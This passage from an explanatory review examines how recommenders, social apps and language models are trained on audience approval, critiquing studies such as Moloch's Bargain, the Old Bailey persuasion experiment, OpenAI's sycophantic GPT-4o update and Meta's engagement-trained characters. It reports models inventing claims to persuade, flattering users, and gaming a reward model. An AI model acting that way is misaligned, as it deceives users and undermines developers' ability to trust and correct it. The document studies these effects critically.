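These fans were simulated with randomly chosen playlists, so no real group had to organise itself. Sixty playlists are few enough that a record company could create them with fake accounts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner distinguish their method from such fraud because real fans use the playlists they keep. If the fans of a thousand artists all used this method, their songs would compete for the same places and the gains would be much smaller, but any artist whose fans did nothing might fall further behind.

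### Paying to make an app disappear

People also affect one another just by being on an app. A student might dislike Instagram but stay because all her friends make their plans there. Suppose that being on Instagram with her friends is worth −$10 a month to her, being the only one without it is worth −$60, and nobody having it is worth $0. She would demand $50 a month to leave by herself, but she would pay $10 a month for everyone to leave. The $50 could therefore be mistaken for proof that she values the app.

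Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. Such a trap can exist only when other people's use of a product harms those who don't use it. The usual measure of an app's value is the payment one person would need to give it up while everyone else keeps using it, so it misses this harm.

The researchers looked for such traps among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student went through three sets of choices about deactivating an account for four weeks:

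1. The student chose between keeping the account and deactivating it for various amounts of money, while everyone else stayed.
2. The student made the same choices on the assumption that the researchers had also asked all other participating students at the university to deactivate, in exchange for payment.
3. The student decided for everyone, choosing whether all participating students, including the student, would deactivate. The amounts offered could be negative, so students could pay to make it happen.

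A computer would draw the actual offer at random, so students who overstated their price would gain nothing and would miss offers they would have liked to accept.

| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need if others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
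| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The drop between the first two rows is an ordinary network effect. The third row is surprising because, on average, people who needed to be paid about $50 to quit the app by themselves would pay to have it gone from their campus.

A later paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), includes students who don't use the apps, which raises the average amount to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. Among users who would prefer a world without the app they use, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

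### How far to trust the amounts

The third set of choices would take effect only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. This was unlikely, because the company that supplied the participants had an average of only 7% of these colleges' undergraduates on its panel, but participants in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely would pay even more to get rid of the app, which Bursztyn and colleagues take as a sign that their estimates are conservative. Still, people have less reason to think hard about a choice that will probably never take effect. Bursztyn (2025) describes the TikTok scenarios as "hypothetical" in the study's trial registry entry.

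Only 57% of the students who used TikTok and 46% of those who used Instagram agreed to take part, and the students who refused probably like the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. The sample was mostly female, and the study took place during the summer holidays, when students see less of each other and may rely more on their phones. The results may not apply to other adults or to children.

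Participants may also have been expressing a general dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone habits. The researchers checked this by running the same experiment with map apps, which people wanted to keep even when deciding for everyone. That rules out a dislike of apps in general, but some students may disapprove of TikTok without suffering from its existence.

According to the 2026 account, 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than a permanent end. The two measures are correlated across individuals, but the gap between them is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than the $24 figure. For Instagram, the average is close to zero and users are split almost evenly.

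If such traps exist, a platform can win users by making it worse to stay away, rather than by making the app better or more addictive. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. They suggest that regulators look at such features and that groups of students agree on shared limits. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

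### When users can leave for a rival

The models by Cen and Shirali, the music player, and the playlist study each involve only one recommender. In practice, a viewer with a bad feed can open another app, which changes her choices in several ways.

Instead of steering her feed, the horror fan who likes 50 of every 100 recommendations could move to an app whose categories fit her better. The threat of losing her would give the first app a reason to improve its own categories. But if she has spent months training her feed, she would have to start again on the new app, which gives her a reason to stay. She could also use one app for horror and another for comedy, much as some participants in the music study keep several accounts.

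A rival app also reduces what a listener loses by refusing. Suppose the listener who wants calm music can use another app on the days when she refuses the singer, and that each such day is worth 1 to her. She then loses nothing by refusing, and she needs to look only six days ahead, instead of eight, for the effort to be worthwhile. This works only if she opens the first app and turns the singer down before leaving. If she goes straight to the rival, the first app logs no refusal and may have no data showing why she stayed away.

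Someone in a collective trap gains little by quitting an app on her own, because her friends are still on it. Bursztyn and colleagues find negative values both among people who use one platform and among those who use several. If a whole campus left TikTok for Instagram, the trap might move with it. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* found that a collective TikTok ban makes other social apps more valuable to people, which is consistent with this concern. According to the 2026 account, having more separate platforms would probably not solve the problem by itself.

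No published experiment seems to have tested whether people steer a feed more or less when they can switch to a competing one. Researchers could start with the music player by giving half the participants a second player with a different algorithm, letting both players respond to feedback, and counting likes, skips and switches. If people with a second player give less feedback and leave instead, competing platforms would have to learn from departures, which indicate a problem without identifying it.

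## What happens when language models are trained to win audiences?

A recommender system chooses among things that people have already posted. A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, writes the content itself, so training it on an audience's reactions changes the words people read. Such training can produce false claims without anyone asking for them, much as the pursuit of views leads human creators to clickbait. In a hypothetical example, a model writes two sales pitches for each product, and 2% of its pitches mention a feature that the product lacks. Readers prefer a false pitch to an honest one 60% of the time. If the developer keeps only the preferred pitch from each pair and the model learns to imitate those pitches exactly, the share of false pitches rises to 2.4% after one round and to 11% after ten. If readers preferred the false pitch only 40% of the time, the same training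 would reduce that share.

El and Zou (2025) claim in *Moloch's Bargain* that language models competing for audiences will succeed by becoming less honest. They tested this with sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, a god whose worshippers were said to sacrifice children to him, as a name for races to the bottom that nobody wants but nobody can leave.

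### Two drafts and twenty characters

The experiment used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, small models from Alibaba and Meta that anyone can download. Training went like this:

1. The model reads a real product description, a politician's biography or a news article, and writes two versions of a message based on it. Its instructions tell it to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.
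2. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays 20 characters. Each character comments on both versions and picks one. The two characters that the paper prints as examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.
3. The model trains on the version that most characters chose, including the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In a second variant, it also learns to predict the characters' comments.

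El and Zou used 1,024 products, politicians or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, which almost any company could afford.

In the tests, each trained model competed against its untrained version for the characters' votes and won between 50.1% and 57.5% of them. Qwen barely improved at selling but did best with posts, while Llama did best at selling. The two trained versions of each model also competed with each other, and the version trained on comments won four of the six match-ups, mostly by small margins.

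El and Zou also tested one of these gains on people. They recruited 40 participants online, dropped two who failed attention checks, and showed the rest pairs of pitches for 49 products. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated shoppers. The significance test treats all 925 answers as independent, although each person gave about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the paper's p-value implies. Still, the result suggests that the simulated shoppers' choices at least partly reflected people's preferences.

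### What the checks found

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked every message for harmful content. These are the shares it flagged, averaged over three runs of the check:

| Flagged content | Qwen untrained | Qwen trained on winners | Qwen trained on winners and comments | Llama untrained | Llama trained on winners | Llama trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
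| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose after training. The clearest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell under both training methods, from about 80 to 57 with the second. Even after training, Qwen's posts contained less disinformation than Llama's, so the choice of model mattered more here than the training.

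These checks define "disinformation" narrowly, as any figure that the source doesn't contain. In the paper's example, an article says that a bombing in Quetta killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post says 80. The check would miss a false claim without a number in it, and would flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. The check for populism looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many human candidates use. El and Zou labelled 100 of the messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88, so the checks mostly detect what they are worded to detect, which may not amount to deception or harm.

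Some of the changes are too small to mean much. The rate of deceptive pitches from Llama rose from 2.28% to 2.60% with the second training method, but the whole increase comes from one of the three runs of the check. In the other two, the trained and untrained models both scored 2.54%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, describing its members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more votes, but the harms were less consistent. Populism rose by 19% on average and deceptive selling by 18%. Disinformation in campaign messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. In Qwen's posts, disinformation fell with the first training method and rose by 77% with the second. The rise in populism was therefore the most consistent effect, although populism is also the hardest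 of these to call a harm.

### Where the headline figures come from

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. In two of these three pairs, the gain and the harm come from different models, although the abstract reads as if they came from the same one.

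| | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the model that made the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama trained on winners | Llama trained on winners and comments | Deception up 5.7% |
| Elections | Llama trained on winners and comments | Qwen trained on winners | Disinformation up 26.2%, populism up 8.5% |
| Posts | Qwen trained on winners and comments | The same model | Disinformation up 188.6% |

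Combining results from different models doesn't always make the abstract exaggerate the harm, since disinformation rose more in the model that gained the most votes than in the one the abstract uses. But the 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is the largest increase in any of the paper's results, and it omits the 28.9% drop in disinformation in Llama's posts after the same training.

The gains and harms are also reported in different units. The "7.5% boost" is a gain of 7.5 percentage points, because the trained model won 57.5% of choices instead of 50%. The 188.6% increase is relative to a very low starting rate and amounts to 3.1 percentage points. El and Zou describe the gains as modest and the harms as disproportionate, but in percentage points each gain in the abstract is larger than the harm in the same model.

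These numbers also limit how much invented figures could have contributed to the success. If every additional post with an invented figure won its comparison, when it would otherwise have had an even chance, the trained model's share of the votes would rise by half of 3.1 points, or about 1.6. The other 6 points must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or false claims that the check doesn't detect. In the human test, at most one or two of the 49 pitches are likely to have been deceptive by the paper's measure, so deception can't explain why people preferred them.

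Audience approval may not have caused the increase in invented figures, either. If a model learns to imitate the better of two drafts exactly, the share of false posts can at most double, but disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled. Qwen may have learned a broader habit, such as using more numbers. Chance may also explain some of the increase. In the experiment with the second audience, untrained Qwen's disinformation rate was 2.70% rather than 1.66%, even though the audience can't affect an untrained model's posts.

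El and Zou compare their trained models with untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen drafts. That control would show what fine-tuning does by itself. Qwen's results on sales pitches suggest that this matters, because deception rose from 0.91% to 1.43% even though the model gained almost no advantage, winning just 50.1% of choices.

### Is a rival necessary?

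El and Zou attribute the harms to competition, but their models never train against a rival, since both drafts used in training come from the same model. In the tests, the opponent is either the untrained model or the version trained by the other method, and neither side adapts to the other. A company with no competitors could train its chatbot on its customers' preferences in the same way.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a model with no rival. It plays a prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey court and has three rounds to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. It receives a list of the evidence, so the researchers can count the claims it invents. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely the more reward they earn, and based the reward almost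 entirely on how far the juror's belief moved.

Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained to act as prosecutors. When a juror initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, the trained models raised that estimate by 86 percentage points, compared with 49 and 37 before training. They also invented more than six claims per case, up from about one. They made fewer false claims to a juror who started at 50%, so an audience that is harder to persuade may bring out more dishonesty. Training also led the models to invent more claims when they sold houses or gave nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

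This effect clearly doesn't require rivalry. The Old Bailey result looks much stronger than El and Zou's, probably because the training was more intensive and the reward measured persuasion directly. The same model both played the juror and checked for invented claims, which is one reason for caution.

False claims were among the tactics most closely associated with persuading the juror, but so were some honest tactics, including logical argument, and the reward didn't distinguish between them. When Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each dishonest or coercive tactic, the models used less than half as many of these tactics as before training. They still became about a quarter more persuasive, though this was a much smaller gain than without the penalty. Results improved further if the models first learned from honest examples written by a stronger model. Models taught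 to recognise their own fabrications became almost perfect at spotting invented claims but kept making them.

Competition could affect whether firms train their models with the penalty, a decision that neither experiment includes. A firm without competitors can accept a slightly less persuasive model in return for a more honest one. If two firms sell similar products, the one that drops the penalty may take customers from the other, as in the autoplay example.

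Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of *Moloch's Bargain*, but several papers from 2026 study related questions:

- In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that revise their own strategies compete for bids, and drift towards deception when winning is their only goal. Honest agents can win too, but they need more forceful rhetoric, and their methods transfer less well to new situations.
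- *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) lets sellers and buyers, both language models, meet repeatedly. Buyers could punish cheating by going elsewhere, but they mostly look at prices, so sellers get away with widespread fraud. Sellers with instructions to care about fairness or efficiency behaved much better.
- *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no significant increase in lying when small-scale training favoured the company in customer-service conversations. With only a few models and a modest amount of data, it could easily have missed a small effect.

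The customer-service paper also found that some training made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. El and Zou's checks count flagged messages, so they would miss an increase in how often lies succeed.

Real buyers, unlike simulated ones, eventually receive the product and can check the claims made about it. In one of El and Zou's examples, the trained model generates the claim that a watch case is made of silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. A customer who gets a hard plastic case can return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication this way. Readers of a post about a distant bombing have less protection, since hardly any of them will ever check the number of deaths.

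### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, because the update made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

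ChatGPT's training combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company calls this an early assessment, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this has not been proven.

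OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. None was specifically for sycophancy, and the results of the general ones looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Such a trial is poorly suited to finding this kind of fault. If a company trains and tests a model on people's approval, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both. OpenAI's experts were useful because they judged the model by another standard. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behaviour contradicted OpenAI's published guidelines, which have a section against sycophancy.

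OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

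The GPT-4o case is better evidence than either simulation that training for approval can make a model behave worse, because the users were real. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI did not attribute the problem to pressure from rivals, and a monopolist that relied on the same ratings could have made the same mistake. The case is also more encouraging than the simulations, because users could complain and OpenAI quickly reversed the update. But excessive praise is easy to notice. A model that became only slightly more agreeable with each update might please users in every trial and never cause an outcry.

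### Chatbots inside the feed

Meta openly trains some of its chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta launched them publicly in July 2024 and had released eight improved versions by April 2025.

For each version of the chatbot, Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies people find most engaging, then trained the chatbot to write replies that score highly. The reward model was trained mainly on comparisons of pairs of replies by paid annotators. Meta also used real conversations to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write back within ten minutes, and used these predictions to help choose which replies the chatbot learned from.

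Meta then compared each new version with the previous one for a week, usually on 10% of traffic each. It measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much active users used them (depth). Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The characters also became much better at following their creators' instructions.

The exception was version 12. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually often, but depth fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to satisfy the users whose preferences the model was supposed to represent. Meta noticed the problem because it was measuring engagement directly, and it now treats rates above 65% as a warning.

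Nie and colleagues describe layers of safety checks, and their results show no sign that the characters became more deceptive. But engagement is no better a measure of users' welfare in a chat than in a feed. People could reply within ten minutes to a character that writes good stories or to one that makes lonely users feel guilty about leaving.

These characters compete with the feed for people's evenings, but neither engagement figures nor user numbers show how many minutes they take from the feed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week at the time of the withdrawal. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts as much in that figure as someone who talks to it for three hours every night. The first person has probably replaced a web search, and only the second is likely to be watching less video.

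A diversion ratio between chatbots and feeds would show how closely they compete. The 2023 payment experiment with Facebook and Instagram users doesn't provide one, because its results would have counted any chatbot use under the web browser or other apps. For advertising, it also matters who owns the chatbot. Meta loses the time that users move from Instagram's videos to another company's chatbot, but it might still sell ads if they move to a chatbot character inside Instagram.

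## Do users gain when an AI agent chooses among platforms for them?

Someone who wants to learn to tune a guitar normally opens an app first, and that app's recommender system then decides which videos she can choose from. With a user agent, she would first say what she wants. The agent would then pass her request to several platforms and shortlist the best of their proposals. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this an agentic recommendation market in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*. Platforms in such a market compete for places on the agent's shortlist rather than to be the app she opens.

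An agent like this could save the user time, as Simon wanted a filter to do. Whether the user also gets better recommendations depends on whether the agent can tell good proposals from those that are merely persuasive.

### Six platforms and three places

Hong and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University and the Chinese technology company Tencent, built a simulated market from Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports goods. Language models play the users, the agents and the platforms. One round goes like this:

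1. The researchers take a real customer's history and set aside the last item that the customer rated at least four stars. A model writes a request for which this item, the target, would be a strong answer but not the only one.
2. The agent summarises the request and the customer's history, and sends the summary to six platforms.
3. Each platform proposes one item from its own catalogue and explains why it fits.
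4. The agent ranks the six proposals and shows the user the top three.
5. The simulated user buys one of the three or nothing. Neither the user, the agent nor the platforms know which item is the target.

For comparison, other simulated users entered one of the six platforms at random and saw three of its items. The target was among the candidates in about a fifth of these cases and in nearly nine tenths of the cases with an agent. Users with an agent bought the target 4.2 to 4.8 times as often.

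Much of this gain is built into the simulation. Every item has one main platform, and each of the other five has a 10% chance of carrying it, so a user who enters a platform at random has a 25% chance of finding one that stocks the target. A platform that stocks the target is set to offer it at least 80% of the time, so the user's chance of being offered the target is about 20%. Under the same rules, an agent that asks all six platforms has a chance of about 87%. Hong and colleagues publish this calculation as a check on the simulation.

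Real shoppers usually have some idea of where to look, so they would do better than if they picked a platform at random. The gain would also shrink if platforms stocked the same things. If all six carried every item, then under the same rules a single platform would have an 80% chance of offering the target, and the agent would have an almost 100% chance of finding it. An agent that searched TikTok, Reels and Shorts might find little more than a search of just one would, because so many clips appear on all three.

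Asking more platforms helped only up to a point. When Hong and colleagues raised the number of platforms from 6 to 24, the target was among the proposals 8 percentage points more often. But it made the shortlist about 14 points less often, and users bought it 13 points less often, because many more proposals were competing for the same three places. When the shortlist had six places instead of one, the target appeared on it 38 points more often, but purchases of the target rose by only about 2 points.

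These drops may overstate the harm to users. The requests allowed for several good answers, so another item on the shortlist could have suited users just as well. The researchers also spread the same stock over more catalogues as they added platforms, so the number of platforms was not the only thing that changed.

### Confident platforms and a record of their claims

The researchers gave each platform one of three styles. Strict platforms stressed evidence and limitations, balanced ones weighed benefits against drawbacks, and exaggerating ones were confident and mentioned mainly the positives. None was allowed to invent facts about a product. El and Zou's models, by contrast, had learned what sells from simulated audiences. Each style was given to a third of the platforms, but the exaggerating ones took 73–78% of the top places on the shortlists.

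Hong and colleagues then let the agent keep records. After each purchase, a model wrote a review on the user's behalf. The record-keeping system compared the review with the platform's claim and stored a short note on how reliable the claim was. The agent read up to ten notes per platform before ranking new proposals. With these records, the exaggerating platforms' share of top places fell to 36–41%, and users bought the target about 6 points more often.

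The notes rate the accuracy of a platform's claims, even when the user dislikes the product. In one case, a platform offered a guitarist a bass speaker and warned that it might respond differently from a guitar speaker. He returned it because its sound lacked bite, but the platform still got a high reliability rating because its warning had been right.

When each agent learned only from its own user, exaggerating platforms took 57% of top places over the first 50 requests in each product category, compared with 39% when all agents pooled their records. After 100 requests, or roughly eight per simulated user, the gap had fallen to under 5 percentage points.

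The platforms in this test were easy to learn about because they never changed their style. A real platform that had lost its top places could improve its record by describing cheap items honestly, while exaggerating about expensive ones. The same model ranked the proposals, made the purchases and judged the claims, but the pattern held when the researchers used three other models for these tasks.

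A platform would not see the problem in its sales figures, because users' purchase rate was about 10 percentage points higher when every platform exaggerated and no agent kept records than when every platform was strict. Exaggeration also gave the greatest advantage when platforms had the same stock. With identical catalogues and no records, the exaggerating version won 97.5% of the cases in which platforms with different styles had proposed the top-ranked item.

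### How often an agent has to check

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study when an agent leaves a user at least as well off as the platform she used before. In their model, platforms can change how much they exaggerate from one round to the next. An item has a true value *r* between 0 and 1, and the platform reports a value of

*A* = *r* + λ(1 − *r*)

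where λ is the degree of exaggeration. At λ = 0 the report is honest, and at λ = 1 the platform claims that the item is perfect. An item worth 0.6 gets a reported value of 0.8 if λ is 0.5.

If the agent keeps no records, every platform claiming perfection is an equilibrium. The agent can't tell the proposals apart, so it picks each of the *n* platforms with probability 1/*n*. A platform that made a more modest claim would be picked less often. The equilibrium is "weak" because changing λ never helps a platform but doesn't always hurt it. For example, a platform whose items really are perfect reports 1 whatever λ it chooses.

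An AI agent can leave a user worse off than if she had no agent. Suppose her usual platform offers items worth 0.9 and another offers items worth 0.5, but both claim their items are worth 1. An agent that picks between them at random gives her an average of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

An agent that keeps records can correct for exaggeration even if the platforms stay dishonest. Once the user has tried an item, the agent knows its true value and subtracts the exaggeration it found from that platform's later reports. For example, if two platforms both keep claiming a value of 1, but one exaggerates by 0.1 and the other by 0.5, the agent can correctly score their later items at 0.9 and 0.5 after the user has tried one item from each.

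The agent learns about a platform only when the user tries something from it, and that may be a bad item. Zheng and colleagues prove that her average result is at least as good as on her original platform if

*T* ≥ *n*Ψ / (*G* − δ/2ν)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *T* is the number of items she has tried through the agent.
- *n* is the number of platforms.
- *G* is a lower limit on how much she would gain per item, compared with her original platform, if all reports were honest.
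- δ is the most by which the gap between a platform's reports and the true values can vary over time. A platform that always overstates by the same amount has a δ of 0, however large the overstatement.
- ν is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Near 0, it almost always picks the highest score.
- Ψ is the cost of checking one platform. It depends on ν and on η, the weight that the agent's record gives to the latest item. If η = 1, only the latest item counts and Ψ = 1 − e^(−1/ν).

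Take ν = 0.5, η = 1, *G* = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. Ψ is then 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.865, and the denominator is 0.2 − 0.1/(2 × 0.5) = 0.1. With 10 platforms, *T* must be at least 8.65/0.1, which rounds up to 87 items. With 20 platforms, it must be at least 173. The requirement also rises steeply as exaggeration becomes less predictable:

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.15 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 platforms | 44 items | 87 items | 173 items | No guarantee |
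| 20 platforms | 87 items | 173 items | 346 items | No guarantee |

A keen viewer may watch 87 short videos in an evening, but someone who buys one thing a week would need 20 months to make 87 purchases. Having more users doesn't speed up learning, because each agent learns only from its own user.

An agent that chooses less randomly makes better use of real differences between platforms, but changes in exaggeration mislead it more. With ν = 0.1 instead of 0.5, the term δ/(2ν) rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the guarantee holds only if *G* is above 0.5.

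The formula gives a sufficient number of items, but fewer may be enough. In one simulation with 16 platforms, the formula gave 1,465 rounds, but users were already better off on average after 128.

Early losses can be severe, though. Suppose 100 platforms all claim perfection. The user's original platform is worth 0.5, one other is worth 1, and the remaining 98 are worth nothing. After 50 items, her average is at most 0.03. Even if the agent finds the perfect platform early, it keeps trying the untested ones because they have the same score. An agent that stayed with a platform once it had proved perfect would avoid much of this loss.

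### Gains in one simulated market, losses in another

Zheng and colleagues also simulated 128 users, each with an agent that compared 16 platforms over 4,096 rounds. The platforms learned by trial and error how much to exaggerate. One market used invented items. The other used 2,048 real products from Amazon's musical instruments category, which the researchers grouped into virtual platforms. These are the average gains per item over the original platform:

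| | Agent without records | Agent with records | Users worse off despite records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items | −0.039 | +0.048 | 33% |
| Amazon products | −0.014 | −0.008 | 67% |

In the Amazon-based market, users did worse on average than on their original platform, even with records. The loss was small, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.016 to just above zero) doesn't rule out a tiny gain.

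Users would have lost about 0.007 even if every report had been honest, so exaggeration wasn't the main cause of this loss. The best item available in each round would have gained them only 0.039, because their original platforms already suited them fairly well, and the randomness in the agent's choices lost them 0.046.

The result also depends on how the researchers define value. They used the similarity between a product's description and the user's query, but in the few real ratings available, this similarity was weakly or even negatively related to how much people liked a product. When the researchers used predicted ratings instead, users gained about 0.009. Predicted ratings aren't clearly a better measure, because the prediction model did no better than a simple baseline. An agent with records did better than one without them under both definitions, so that finding is more dependable.

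The two papers come from the same Tsinghua and Tencent team, so they don't confirm each other independently.

### When rival biases cancel out

Zheng and colleagues' agent has to learn from experience how far it can trust each platform. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead assume that a user knows how each provider's AI behaves before relying on it, and they are much more optimistic about competition. In their example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Each system is meant to help patients recover, but it also favours its sponsor's drug.

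As an example with invented numbers, suppose half the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B, and she can't tell which. The right drug is worth 0.8 to a patient and the wrong one 0.5. The adviser sponsored by A's maker values the patient's result, plus 0.2 if she prescribes A or minus 0.2 if she prescribes B. The other adviser has the opposite bias.

If only A's adviser exists, it always recommends A. Patients then get an average of 0.65, no better than if the doctor had guessed. The adviser gets 0.85, compared with 0.80 if it gave honest advice.

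When B's adviser is added, it gets 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 while the doctor keeps prescribing A. If it gives honest advice, the doctor switches to it and patients get 0.80. The adviser also gets 0.80, because she then prescribes each drug equally often. A's adviser can't win her back, since no one can offer her more than 0.80.

This works because the two biases cancel, so the average of the advisers' interests equals the patient's. Collina and colleagues prove a general version for a user who picks the provider that serves her best. Suppose some weighted average of the providers' interests, apart from a constant, always stays within ε of hers. Then in every equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. If she got less, at least one provider would gain by behaving like the aligned one so that she would pick it.

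Competition fails if the advisers share a bias. If A's maker sponsored both advisers, each would get 0.85 if the doctor always prescribed A, but only 0.80 if she got honest advice. So neither would have a reason to become honest, and patients would stay at 0.65.

The distinction matters for platforms funded by advertising. Each wants viewers to spend time on its own service instead of a rival's, and these biases can cancel out like those of the rival drug companies. But all the platforms gain if viewers sleep less and watch more, so having more such platforms to choose from wouldn't remove the shared bias toward more viewing.

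Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of imperfect models can match a person's values more closely than any single model. They had a language model reword one prompt 100 times and used each version to judge 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted combination had 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings the reduction was over 70%, although a plain average did worse than the best single version. The rewordings were all attempts at the same goal, so their errors were more likely to cancel out than the biases of real companies. But a combination also came closer than any single model to real people's answers in opinion surveys.

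The theory makes the strong assumptions that providers reach an equilibrium in a very complicated game, that they can't change their systems afterwards, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that the model has only one kind of user.

### How well AI agents shop

These theories mostly represent the quality of the agent's judgment with an assumption about randomness. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested that judgment in a simulated market where language models shop on behalf of customers and respond on behalf of businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer might want a certain dish and outdoor seating at the lowest price. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

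When Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. When the agents had to search for themselves, the commercial models did worse, but still better than if they had chosen the cheapest restaurant that served the dish.

The AI agents made worse choices when they were given more search results. When they got 100 results instead of 3, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown. All of them also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. If agents chose among platforms this way, platforms would gain more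 from responding quickly than from improving their offers.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how AI agents choose products in a mock online shop called ACES. The shop shows eight products in two rows of four, and the researchers can change any product's price, rating, position or label.

The agents didn't always choose the better product. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time, but Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Newer models generally made fewer mistakes, and all the models in both studies are now at least a year old, so current agents may well do better.

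Position also affected which products agents chose. Allouah and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to pick a product when it was in the top row as when it was directly below. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when agents received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

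Sellers can exploit such habits. When the researchers had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to AI shoppers, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. One round of rewriting produced a significant gain in a quarter of the experiments.

### Who controls the agent?

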